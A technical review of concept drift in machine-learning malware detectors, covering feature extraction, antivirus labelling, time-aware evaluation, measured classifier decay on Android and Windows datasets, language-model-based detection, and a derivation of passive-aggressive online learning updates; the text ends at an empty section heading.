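# Concept drift and online passive-aggressive learning in malware detection

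## Malware classifiers, data streams and concept drift

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or locking files until their owner pays. Antivirus companies long detected it with signatures, patterns that analysts extracted by hand from known samples. Analysts cannot keep up with the current volume by hand. VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with dozens of antivirus products, processes about 1.8 million samples a day, according to *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez et al., 2026). Researchers have therefore turned to classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell malicious files from benign ones.

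A malware classifier reflects the software that existed when it was trained. As software changes and malware authors rework their code to avoid detection, the classifier makes more errors. Machine learning researchers call this kind of change in the data "concept drift". One remedy is online learning, which can update the classifier after each new labelled file. The passive-aggressive algorithm, an online method, leaves the classifier unchanged if it classified the file correctly and confidently, and otherwise changes it just enough to do so.

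### From a file to a score

A classifier takes numbers as input, so the first step is to convert each file into a list of numbers called a feature vector. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes a scheme for Android apps that later benchmarks still follow. The scheme extracts strings from each app's manifest and code. The manifest, a file included in every Android app, lists the permissions the app requests, the hardware it uses, the names of its components and the system events it listens for. The code provides network addresses, calls to sensitive operating system functions (API calls) and the permissions those calls actually use. The whole collection of apps contained about 545,000 distinct strings. Each app becomes a vector with one position per string, holding 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if not.

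Training gives every string *s* a weight *w*, positive if the string points towards malware and negative if it points the other way. A linear classifier then adds up the weights of the strings it finds:

score(x) = sum of *w*(*s*) over all strings *s* in the app

If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector labels the app malware. FakeInstaller, the most common malware family in the Drebin data (a family is a group of samples with shared code or behaviour), hid inside copies of popular apps and sent text messages to expensive numbers. Averaged over the family, the call sendSMS contributed 1.12 to the score, the permission SEND_SMS 0.84 and the telephony hardware entry 0.57. Suppose an app contains these three strings and two harmless ones with invented weights of −0.60 and −0.40. Its score is 1.53, so with a threshold of zero the detector flags it. Now suppose the malware's author stops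 sending text messages and instead steals contacts through a function that no training app used. The first three strings disappear, and the new function adds nothing to the score because it has no position in the vector. The score drops to −1.00, and the detector labels the app benign.

Other features describe a program's structure. Kamol and colleagues map which functions in an app call which others and reduce the map to 2,793 numbers, many of them about links to security-critical API calls. Researchers can also count short runs of instructions, or of neighbouring blocks in the control-flow graph, which shows the order in which parts of a program can execute. Researchers discard most raw features, whatever their source. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) started with 9.69 million strings from Android apps and kept 4,561 after dropping those that hardly varied.

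### Where labels come from

Training also requires labeled files, but at this scale the true class of a file is rarely known. Researchers instead label a file by how many antivirus engines flag it, using a service such as VirusTotal, which returns verdicts from about 70 engines. The threshold varies between studies. Arp and colleagues labeled an app malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners flagged it. Haque and colleagues label a file malware if at least four engines flag it and benign if none do, and they discard files flagged by one to three.

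Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, calculated that a threshold of four votes discards over 56% of the non-benign apps in AndroZoo, a large public archive of Android software. They suspected that strict thresholds keep the malware that is easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed. When they rebuilt two well-known datasets with a threshold of two, a leading classifier did clearly worse on one and about the same on the other. They recommend a threshold of two.

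Human analysts' labels rest on better evidence, but there are far fewer of them. *AndroTruth* (2025) takes its labels only from experts' technical reports and covers 8,172 samples over ten years, a tiny fraction of what VirusTotal receives in a day. It also shows that antivirus labels change over time, with about 19% of the Drebin malware samples getting a different family name when rescanned.

Votes also take time to settle. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues rescanned 14,423 new Windows files with 65 engines every day for more than a year. More than half of the changes in an engine's verdict were reversed the next day. From day 50 to the end of the study, only 9.37% of files kept the same verdict from every engine. Labelling a file as malicious when a set number of engines flag it makes the label much more stable, but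 the best threshold changes over time. In *Maat* (2020), the accuracy of fixed thresholds fluctuated within four months, especially for recently developed apps. VirusTotal also rescans a file only when a user asks. The newest files therefore have the least reliable labels, although they are the most useful for keeping a detector up to date. Yet 104 of the 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed relied on a single snapshot of the votes.

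### Counting errors when malware is rare

Four measures recur in this literature. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy, the share of all files that the detector gets right, sounds more natural and misleads badly. Arp and colleagues had 5,560 malicious apps and 123,453 benign ones. A "detector" that called everything benign would score 95.7% accuracy on that collection and catch nothing. Drebin itself reached 94% recall at a false positive rate of 1%. With those two rates held fixed, the other measures depend on how common malware is:

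| Share of malware | Accuracy | Accuracy of "always benign" | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% | 90.0% | 91% | 0.93 |
| 4.3% (Drebin data) | 98.8% | 95.7% | 81% | 0.87 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 9% | 0.16 |

When one app in a thousand is malicious, a detector that labels every app benign can have higher accuracy than one that catches malware, and more than nine in ten of the latter's alarms can be false. F1 penalizes the detector that catches nothing but, unlike recall, also depends on the proportion of malware. Many Android studies, such as *DRMD* (2025), therefore fix malware at about 10% of the test data. Haque and colleagues aimed for 50% but could not find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 to 2025, so part of any drop in F1 in those years comes from the lower proportion of malware.

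### What concept drift is

Write *x* for a file's feature vector and *y* for its label, +1 for malware and −1 for benign. At any moment the incoming files follow a joint probability distribution P(x, y). Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define concept drift as any difference in this distribution between two points in time. Two ways of factoring it show where the difference can lie:

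P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y)

P(x) changes when the mix of software changes. For example, Google adds functions to Android, developers adopt them, and new feature vectors appear even though nothing has become more or less malicious. This is usually called virtual drift. It seems to be a problem for malware classifiers, although *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) treats it as harmless to the classifier itself and as a source of false alarms and needless retraining. There is no reason to expect a classifier to be right about kinds of software that were rare in its training data. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin's classifier on apps from Google Play and got an F1 of 0.78 on other Google Play apps, but 0.27 on apps from other markets, though the markets may differ in more than P(x).

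P(y) changes when malware becomes more or less common, for example during a large criminal campaign. This can change the sensible verdict on an app even if malicious and benign apps look the same as before. Suppose a feature vector is 20 times as common among malware as among benign apps. If 10% of apps are malicious, Bayes' rule gives odds of 20 × 10/90, or a 69% chance that an app with this vector is malware. If 2% are malicious, the chance is 29%, and the sensible verdict changes from malicious to benign.

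P(y given x) can also change because the same features come to indicate a different class, which is the core case of real drift. Gama and colleagues mention spammers who adopt phrases such as "Facebook support" that used to occur in legitimate mail. The malware equivalent would be a trojan with exactly the permissions and API calls of an ordinary messaging app. Unlabelled files can reveal a shift in P(x), but detecting this kind of change generally requires labels, which arrive late for malware.

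Researchers disagree somewhat about whether drift in malware is real or virtual. *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) classes it as virtual, because the data vary while the concept of malware stays the same. That is fair for whole files, because a program that steals passwords is malicious in any year. But a classifier works from feature vectors that leave out most of the file, and two programs with identical vectors can do different things. Whether a given change counts as real or virtual therefore depends partly on the choice of features.

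Drift also varies in pace. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) assigns each drift a start and an end, and calls the distance between them its width. Abrupt drift has zero width, as when a malware author releases a complete rewrite and drops the old version. In gradual drift, the old and new concepts overlap, and the new one supplies a growing share of the files. Chow and colleagues observed this in one dataset, where new malware families steadily displaced older ones from 2015 to 2018. Some writers reserve the term incremental drift for a concept that passes through intermediate forms. In recurring drift, an old concept returns. Industry contacts told Chow and colleagues that they still see malware circulating years after it first appeared, which is a problem for methods that adapt by forgetting older data.

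### Learning and testing in time order

Batch training fits a classifier once, on a stored collection. Arp and colleagues did this on a dedicated machine and sent the finished model, about 280 kilobytes, to the phone. Periodic retraining refits the classifier at intervals, often on a window of recent files. Gama and colleagues explain that the window's length is hard to choose because a short window follows change quickly but gives worse results in stable periods, while a long one does better in stable periods but adapts more slowly.

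Online learning does not require a stored collection of training files. Files arrive as a data stream, in time order, and the classifier must classify each one before its true label is known. When the label arrives, the algorithm updates the classifier's weights and can discard the file. Online learners adapt even when no drift has been detected, but most have no explicit way to forget old examples. New examples only dilute the influence of old ones, so these learners handle slow drift better than sudden drift. Larger updates speed up adaptation but also make the classifier more sensitive to wrong labels.

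Classifiers for data streams need to be tested in time order. Arp and colleagues split their apps at random, two thirds for training and one third for testing, and averaged the results of ten such splits. A random split can put apps from 2012 in the training set and apps from 2010 in the test set, so Drebin's 94% recall is weak evidence of how well it would detect the next year's malware. Test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, keeps the files in order. It tests the current classifier on each file before training on that file, and the running total of losses shows when errors become more frequent. Kamol and colleagues use a coarser version, training on earlier years and testing on later ones.

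Test-then-train usually supplies the correct label immediately after the prediction. When antivirus votes keep changing for weeks, this gives the learner reliable labels sooner than it would get them in practice. The time order of the apps can also be unreliable. Chow and colleagues point out that attackers can easily alter the date stored in an app's code, and found that the dates when VirusTotal first received apps bore little resemblance to the dates when Google Play published them.

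### From changing concepts to changing malware

Researchers studied concept drift long before they applied that work to malware. Schlimmer and Granger's STAGGER (1986) was an early system that learned from single examples while the concept changed. Littlestone's Winnow (1987), a linear classifier, multiplied its weights up or down as examples came in. Widmer and Kubat's FLORA programs (1996) learned from a sliding window of recent examples, and later versions adjusted the window's length and handled concepts that returned. Work on spam filtering then had to deal with people who deliberately changed their messages to evade the classifier.

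In 2012 Singh and colleagues criticised malware detection studies for still assuming that the malware population does not change. But they found very little drift when they examined more than 3,500 Windows samples from three families, spanning over five years. The statistics of consecutive instruction pairs stayed much the same, and a retrained classifier did hardly better than the original. The sample covers only three families, and they warn against generalising from it. Before the analysis, they had also removed the packing, the outer layer that compresses or encrypts a program's code. They attributed the low drift to malware authors developing this layer separately from the malicious code beneath it. If so, the packing, which is meant to defeat scanners, changed faster than the code it protected.

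This conflicts with an assumption behind most drift research, that change does not depend on how well the model performs. Gama and colleagues describe change in the general setting as unexpected and unpredictable, and one of their examples is a sensor that slowly wears out, which happens regardless of the model's accuracy. Haque and colleagues list Android updates and new programming habits among the causes of drift in Android malware, but they rank the adaptive strategies of malware authors above both. One trojan they cite, SoumniBot, scrambles its manifest, the file from which Drebin takes half of its feature sets.

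Whether the source of the data responds to the classifier affects what an experiment on stored data can prove. If it does not respond, replaying an old stream is a fair test of how the classifier would perform on the next one. If malware authors do respond, the stored data reflects their reactions to the detectors in use at the time, but not to the detector being tested. The evidence for every method of keeping a classifier current therefore has to establish whether the source responds.

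## How fast malware detectors decay, and why

Singh and colleagues based their finding of very little drift mainly on two measures. The first, relative temporal similarity, is the cosine similarity between one early sample and each later sample, ordered by the build dates stored in the files. Cosine similarity is 1 when two feature vectors have the same direction and 0 when they have no features in common, so a steady decline would indicate drift. To check the measure, they applied it to samples of Agobot, a malicious program with a construction kit, in which other researchers had switched on one capability after another, and the similarity fell steadily. The second measure tracks two metafeatures, which are single numbers that summarise tens of thousands of features. One is the number of distinct instruction pairs in a sample, and the other is the frequency of the pair that occurs in the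 most samples of the family.

Neither measure showed a trend in the three trojan families, Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient. The samples formed flat bands, which suggests that several versions of each family circulated side by side for years. In the retraining test, three of the four classifier types were at least 98.6% accurate with either the older or the newer training set. The fourth was 71% accurate with the older set and 45% with the newer one.

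This evidence of stability is weaker than its five-year span suggests. About four in five Agent samples have one of three build times, all between 21 and 30 December 2008, and Singh and colleagues suspect that each group began as a single program repacked many times. The benign files were all Windows XP system libraries, which may be easy to tell from trojans in any year. A study of single families also cannot show the arrival of new ones.

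### Testing without knowledge of the future

By 2018 researchers had published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that two testing errors had inflated such scores. One comes from cross-validation, which divides the data at random into parts and tests on each part a classifier trained on the others. The training set then probably contains relatives of almost every malicious file in the test set, including families that a deployed classifier could not yet have met. The other error is a test set with far too much malware. Three constraints remove both:

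1. Every training file is older than every test file.
2. Within each test period, benign and malicious files come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by a function that Android added in between.
3. The share of malware in the test set matches the share in actual use. For Android, Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%, from estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

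They applied the constraints to 129,728 apps, training on 2014 and testing on 2015 and 2016. One of the classifiers was Drebin's. Another, MaMaDroid, models which API calls tend to follow which and takes a vote among many decision trees. The F1 scores depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Malware in training and test sets | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
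| Cross-validation | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time order | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Time order | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

When 90% of the test apps are malware, the decay is barely visible, largely because a detector that called every app malicious would get an F1 score of 0.95. On a balanced set, the same detector would still get 0.67, which matters for systems such as DroidOL, an early online detector whose developers tested it on nearly balanced data.

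To compare classifiers over a whole test period, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT). It takes the F1 score of each of N months and averages the midpoints between neighbouring months:

AUT(F1, N) = 1/(N − 1) × sum over k = 1, …, N − 1 of [F1(k) + F1(k + 1)] / 2

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have midpoints of 0.8 and 0.6, which average to an AUT of 0.7. The same scores in reverse order also give 0.7, so AUT measures the average level, not the speed of decline. Competition organisers now use AUT too. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a benchmark track that ranks detectors by their AUT on apps from 2020 to 2022.

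Over 24 months the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. Decay explains only part of MaMaDroid's poor score. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in its training set from 10% to 50%, without adding newer data, its AUT rose to 0.53, but false alarms increased from 274 to 4,160. For Drebin, old training data explains more of the loss. Monthly retraining with correct labels for every app raised its AUT to 0.82, compared with 0.91 in cross-validation.

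Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps and four test years. Cross-validation gave Drebin and DeepDrebin F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84, but over 48 months their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49. By year, with training on 2014 only:

| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Drebin's score held at about 0.74 for nine months, then dropped to 0.50 by early 2016. After that it fluctuated, partly recovering to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and then falling to 0.14 in the fourth. The neural network had an advantage only in the second year, although it had looked more robust in the two-year test. Kan and colleagues also tested classifiers for Windows programs and PDF files and found less drift.

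These figures depend on the dataset as much as on the classifier. Chow and colleagues ran five detectors on two collections, APIGraph and Transcendent, that both satisfy the *TESSERACT* constraints and cover 2014 to 2018. All five scored higher on APIGraph. Its compilers had counted a file as malware only if 15 antivirus engines flagged it, against four for Transcendent, and had taken benign and malicious apps from different sources. The date of collection also matters. Chow and colleagues rebuilt Transcendent twice by the same rules, once from the apps AndroZoo held in 2019 and once from those it held in 2025. In the 2025 version, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in the training year, so a classifier would face less unfamiliar malware over the same period. They also warn of "temporal luck", where the split date happens to suit one method.

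### Twelve years of Android apps

The longest record comes from Haque and colleagues, whose LAMDA dataset contains just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They trained four standard classifiers on 2013 and 2014 but held back the last month of each year as a test with little drift. The best of the four on those months was LightGBM, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones:

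| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months, 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The same decline appears in the share of malware missed, which does not depend on how common malware was in a given year. Within three years of training, the classifier missed half of the malware. It did not raise more false alarms, so an operator who watched only user complaints would not notice the decline.

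Decay was again irregular. Scores dropped sharply from 2016 to 2017, improved between 2019 and 2022, and dropped again from 2023 to 2024. The scores for the newest years are also based on few samples, since Kamol and colleagues' own benchmark has only 612 malicious apps for 2025, compared with 41,086 for 2020. In a similar experiment on APIGraph, LightGBM trained on 2012 data had an F1 of 0.86 for 2013, 0.67 for 2014 and 0.68 for 2015 to 2018, so the decline stopped after 2014.

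A method that copes with drift in one dataset can therefore fail in another. In *CITADEL*, Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025) tested a leading detector that is retrained on the apps it classifies with the least confidence, after analysts label them. Its F1 score was 0.92 on the seven years of APIGraph data but 0.43 on LAMDA, where their own method scored 0.78.

### New features or shifts in old ones

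One plausible cause of decay is that new malware, like the contact-stealing app in the earlier example, uses features that the classifier's vector lacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?*, separated this from the alternative, a shift in how often the existing features occur in malicious and benign apps. They used about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 benign Android apps from 2015 to 2021, in monthly blocks with one malicious app for every nine benign ones. From the first three months they selected the 20,000 most useful Drebin features and trained a small neural network. They then compared three policies over the next 81 months:

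- never retrain;
- retrain every month on the latest three months, but keep the original 20,000 features;
- retrain every month on the latest three months and select 20,000 features afresh.

The F1 score declined without retraining but stayed high with it. The two retrained versions scored almost the same, though the fixed features did slightly better in later years. The result held with 10,000 or 50,000 features, with a quarter of the training data and with two other types of classifier.

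This is surprising given how much the features changed. The number of distinct strings in the apps grew from about 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million by the end of 2021. By then only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any app, but those were enough. Chen and colleagues found that the new features were almost uncorrelated with the ones they replaced, so they were not merely duplicates. The classifier also gave the new features much larger weights than the old ones, yet they did not improve its classifications.

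Fixed and refreshed features also performed alike on Windows programs in EMBER, a public dataset from 2017 and 2018. A classifier that was never updated lost 17% of its F1 score on that dataset in early 2018. Updating the features did help in one case, when the Android detector DroidEvolver retrained on its own labels, which were often wrong.

The experiment supplied correct labels for every app every month, so it gives an upper bound on what retraining can achieve. With those labels, keeping the feature vector fixed and updating only the weights, which is the easiest case for an online learner, seems to lose almost no performance on these datasets.

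### New families, changing families and benign software

In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (2023), Chow, Kan and colleagues looked for the source of shifts in existing features in the Transcendent dataset, restricting most of the analysis to its five largest malware families. They trained a base classifier on the first six months of 2014. For each later month, they also trained two "oracles" on the same data plus apps from that month. The full oracle received half of the month's apps, and the malware-only oracle received just the malicious apps in that half. They then tested all three classifiers on the other half. Wherever the full oracle outperformed the base classifier, the apps that only the oracle caught indicated the cause.

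Two families accounted for most of these apps. One of them, Dnotua, was absent from the original training data and became common in early 2017. Both of Kan and colleagues' classifiers were also doing badly at that time, on what appears to be the same collection. A classifier trained on any one of the other four families caught at most 1.2% of Dnotua samples. Adding six months of Dnotua samples to the base classifier's training set improved detection considerably, although some dips remained.

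The features involved are consistent with what Chen and colleagues found. To catch Dnotua, the oracle mainly increased the weight of googletagmanager.com, the address of a legitimate tracking service, from 0.7 to 42. The base classifier already included this address as a feature but gave it almost no weight, which was reasonable because it occurs in 39% of benign apps as well as 89% of Dnotua samples. So even an entirely new family can appear as a shift in features the classifier already has.

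The other family, Airpush, was in the training data from the start but changed. To measure such change, Chow, Kan and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the first six months of each family and tested it on later samples of the same family. These classifiers caught 100% of Revmob, 99% of Dnotua and 84% of Dowgin, but only 51% of Airpush and 37% of Kuguo. Some families, like Singh and colleagues' trojans, hardly change, while others change enough to escape detection about half the time or more. *AndroTruth* supports the finding that some families change, using the related task of identifying an app's family. Programs did much worse at this on later samples than when training and test samples were split at random, even with the set of families held fixed.

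Which families are stable is less certain. In LAMDA, Haque and colleagues compared the features of ten long-lived families from one year to the next and found Airpush fairly stable and Dnotua erratic, the reverse of the forensic result. The two methods measure different things. An old classifier can fail after small yearly changes add up, and it keeps working through large changes if the few features it relies on stay the same. We also cannot tell from stored files whether Airpush's authors were reacting to detectors or just updating their software.

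Benign software contributes less to the decay. The full oracle, which had seen the month's benign apps, did only slightly better than the malware-only one, and false alarm rates in LAMDA did not rise. Kan and colleagues' figures are a partial exception, because Drebin produced 596 false alarms in the first two test years and 2,605 in the next two. Growth in the number of apps probably doesn't explain all of that increase.

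None of these Android studies divides the total loss between new and changing families. For Windows, figures in *Trident*, by Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), allow a rough division. They trained boosted decision trees on static features, those that can be read from a file without running it, using malware first seen by September 2019 from the BODMAS dataset. They then recorded how much later malware the trees missed:

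| Month | New families' share of malware | Missed, known families | Missed, new families | Missed, all malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 50.3% | 5.2% |
| September 2020 | 15.1% | 15.3% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

The last column weights the two miss rates by each group's share of the month's malware. Samples from new families were more likely to be missed in both months, a weakness that Saul and colleagues stress. But new families made up a small part of the malware. In this dataset, known families accounted for about 9.5 of the 11.8 percentage points by which the overall miss rate rose, or about four fifths. In Transcendent, one new family caused much of the decay, so the share due to new families varies.

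Analyzing malware by family also leaves out many samples. Of the 41,086 malicious apps that Kamol and colleagues collected for 2020, 25,919 were singletons, meaning they could not be grouped into a family.

### Behavioural features and language models

Static features are easy to alter without changing what a program does. Researchers can instead run a file in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) and record which processes it starts and which files and settings it changes. Saul and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on this behaviour decay more slowly, and whether a large language model can use it better than an ordinary classifier.

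Google's Gemini 3 Pro caught 96% of the malware when asked to classify 1,000 sandbox reports directly, but it also flagged 8.8% of the benign files, far too many for practical use. So Saul and colleagues had it write detection rules instead. It produced 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious samples in the first month, each describing a suspicious behaviour. They discarded rules that failed to run properly, did not match the sample they came from, or matched any of 7,006 benign files, which left 8,648. After grouping similar rules, they labelled a file benign if no rule matched it and malicious if more than six groups did. The language model classified the files in between.

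The decision trees were slightly better than the rules for the first eight months. Then the trees' recall fell, while the rules' recall stayed fairly steady. By September 2020, the rules missed 3.4% of malware from known families and the trees missed 15.3%. Behavioural data alone does not explain the difference, because Neurlux, a neural network trained on the same kind of sandbox reports, beat the rules for about six months and then decayed too. Saul and colleagues suggest that the language model's general knowledge keeps it from relying on coincidences. In one earlier dataset, for example, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malware, and an ordinary classifier would have learned to treat it as a warning sign.

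The rules fail mainly when the sandbox report is nearly empty, because the malware either crashed or detected the sandbox and did nothing. Static features still work on such files, so Trident takes a majority vote among the decision trees, the rules and the language model. Its F1 score averaged 0.982 and was as high at the end of the year as at the start. The decision trees alone averaged 0.966, or 0.978 when retrained every month with fresh labels for 1% of the previous month's files.

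Gemini's training data runs to January 2025, years after the BODMAS files appeared, so it may have included information about the "future" malware, which would break the first *TESSERACT* constraint. Saul and colleagues repeated the rule-writing with malware from 2026 and caught 93.9% of 589 test samples, close to the 94.2% on BODMAS, which makes simple memorisation an unlikely explanation. However, this test provides little evidence about decay, because the training and test samples came from the same year. Without new benign files, they also could not measure false alarms. The main result covers only twelve months of testing, a period in which Drebin also held up for a while.

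*Moirae* (2026) covers a longer period on Android. Its language-model agents classify apps by their behaviour at run time, without training on labelled apps. On apps from 2017 to 2021, the agents' accuracy stayed between 87% and 92%, while that of a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. The agents' recall still dropped to about 77% in 2021, because some malicious behaviour never occurred during the test run. Later knowledge is probably a bigger problem here, since a language model used in 2026 was likely trained on text written after the test apps appeared.

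## The passive-aggressive update and what it guarantees

If a fixed list of features is enough, as Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests, keeping a detector current only requires changing its weights. An online learner can adjust them after each labelled file. A large change may undo what it learned from earlier files, and a small one may leave the next file of the same kind misclassified. Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, proposed making the smallest change that lets the classifier label the new file correctly and with confidence. Shalev-Shwartz, Crammer and colleagues (2003) had presented an earlier version under the same title.

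### Deriving the update

Write w for the list of weights, so that the linear classifier's score for a file x is w·x, and set the threshold at zero. Multiplying the score by the true label y (+1 or −1) gives the margin, which is positive when the verdict is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. The passive-aggressive (PA) algorithm aims for a margin of at least 1 and measures any shortfall with the hinge loss:

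ℓ = max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

A wrong verdict therefore has a loss above 1, and a correct verdict with a margin below 1 has a loss between 0 and 1. Crammer and colleagues admit that the choice of 1 as the target margin is rather arbitrary.

If the loss is zero, the algorithm is passive and keeps its weights. If not, it looks for new weights w′ that

minimise ½‖w′ − w‖² subject to y(w′·x) ≥ 1

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The constraint forces the classifier to learn from the new file, and the distance term preserves what it learned from the old ones.

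The standard method for such problems adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier τ ≥ 0, which gives ½‖w′ − w‖² + τ(1 − y(w′·x)). Setting the derivative with respect to w′ to zero yields

w′ = w + τyx

so the update changes only the weights of features that the file contains. The new margin is the old one plus τ‖x‖², because y² = 1. Making it exactly 1 requires

τ = (1 − y(w·x)) / ‖x‖² = ℓ / ‖x‖²

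When features record only whether a string is present, ‖x‖² is the number of strings in the app. An app with 100 strings and a loss of 0.5 moves the weight of each string by 0.005. The rule spreads the correction evenly because a single label doesn't show which string caused the error.

### Limiting the damage from wrong labels

Plain PA satisfies its constraint however far the weights have to move, so one wrong label can do considerable harm. Crammer and colleagues therefore introduced two variants in which the new weights may fall short of the required margin by an amount ξ, at a price set by the aggressiveness parameter C. PA-I minimises ½‖w′ − w‖² + Cξ, and PA-II minimises ½‖w′ − w‖² + Cξ². Both keep the form w + τyx but take smaller steps:

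PA-I: τ = min(C, ℓ / ‖x‖²)

PA-II: τ = ℓ / (‖x‖² + 1/(2C))

In PA-I, increasing τ reduces the shortfall penalty at a rate of C‖x‖² and raises the distance term at a rate of τ‖x‖². Once τ exceeds C, the distance term grows faster than the penalty falls, so PA-I caps τ at C. In PA-II, the penalty falls more slowly as the shortfall shrinks, so the update always stops a little before the shortfall reaches zero.

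Take a classifier with three features and weights (0.5, −0.5, 0). A malicious file arrives with the first and third features, so x = (1, 0, 1), ‖x‖² = 2 and the score is 0.5. The verdict is right but the margin is too small, with a loss of 0.5. If the label is correct, PA sets τ to 0.25 and the weights become (0.75, −0.5, 0.25). The third feature, which had no weight before, now counts as a sign of malware. If the file arrives with the wrong label, −1, the loss is 1.5 and the rules differ much more. The table includes the perceptron, an older online rule, and uses C = 0.1 for PA-I and PA-II:

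| Rule | τ, correct label | New score | τ, wrong label | New weights, wrong label | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | (−0.50, −0.50, −1.00) | −1.50 |
| PA | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | (−0.25, −0.50, −0.75) | −1.00 |
| PA-I | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | (0.40, −0.50, −0.10) | 0.30 |
| PA-II | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.21 | (0.29, −0.50, −0.21) | 0.07 |

After the update on the wrong label, PA classifies the file as benign. It also misses any other malicious file that has only the first feature, because that feature's weight has fallen from 0.5 to −0.25. PA-I and PA-II still detect both, but they learn more slowly from correct labels. PA-I needs three copies of the correctly labelled file to reach a margin of 1, and PA-II never fully reaches it, because each copy removes only two sevenths of the remaining loss.

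The effect of C also depends on how many strings an app contains. For an app with 100 strings, the PA-I cap of 0.1 makes no difference until the loss exceeds 10, and the extra term in PA-II raises the denominator only from 100 to 105. A value of C that protects one detector against wrong labels may therefore have almost no effect on another with longer feature vectors, unless both scale their vectors to the same length.

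### The perceptron and confidence-weighted rules

The perceptron, which Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, changes its weights only after a wrong verdict, and always by yx. In the example, it makes no update on the correct label, because the verdict was already right, and too large an update on the wrong one. Its step also doesn't depend on the size of the error. A mistake on an app with 100 strings changes that app's score by 100, whereas PA changes the score by exactly the loss. On vectors scaled to length 1, the perceptron's step can instead be too small to move a badly misjudged file to the right side of the boundary.

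In 2001, Herbster analysed essentially the same rule as plain PA. For two classes, plain PA is also identical to MIRA, which Crammer and Singer published in 2003. The 2006 paper added the two softer variants and guarantees for data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly.

All these rules treat a string seen in thousands of apps like one seen for the first time, but confidence-weighted learning distinguishes between them. In *Exact Convex Confidence-Weighted Learning*, Crammer, Dredze and Pereira describe a learner that keeps a Gaussian distribution over weight vectors, with a covariance matrix that represents how uncertain the weights are and how they correlate. After each example, the learner updates the distribution so that a weight vector drawn from it classifies the example correctly with a set probability. These updates change uncertain weights much more than well-established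 ones.

That requirement is as strict as plain PA's, and a wrong label can be just as disruptive. *Adaptive Regularization of Weight Vectors* (Crammer, Kulesza and Dredze, 2009) replaced the requirement with penalties, much as PA-I and PA-II soften PA. The resulting algorithm, AROW, was notably robust to label noise. Drift may suit these methods less well, because the confidence they assign to each weight only grows. If a string common in old malware becomes common in ordinary apps, its weight is among the slowest to change.

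### Noise experiments and the choice of C

Crammer and colleagues tested the three PA variants on artificial data. They drew 4,000 two-dimensional points from two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and averaged the results over ten repetitions. In one experiment they added random noise to the points, and in another they instead flipped each label with a probability of up to 0.3. PA-I and PA-II used C = 0.001 throughout. All three variants made about the same number of errors when there was little noise, but PA-I and PA-II made clearly fewer than plain PA when there was a lot of either kind.

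They then varied C. When it was very small, the loss was high whether or not the labels were noisy, because the weights hardly moved in 4,000 steps. As C increased, noise had a larger effect. On a longer stream of 10,000 points, with 2% of the labels flipped, C = 100 reduced the error much faster at first, but C = 0.001 ended with a lower error. They recommend a small C for noisy data. On images of handwritten digits they used C = 100 and found that larger values gave similar results. The three variants performed almost identically there, and PA-I made fewer mistakes than a perceptron.

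These results support the softer variants only for labels flipped independently of each other, whose effects tended to cancel out. Errors in malware labels probably come in groups, for example when most antivirus engines miss a new family for weeks and all its files arrive labeled as benign. A small C then delays the damage, but the wrong updates still add up. The clouds also never moved, whereas in a drifting stream the slow start seen with C = 0.001 would presumably recur after every change. A large C would therefore be better for drift, although a small one is better for noise. The experiments do not show how to set C when a stream has both.

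### Guarantees against a fixed classifier

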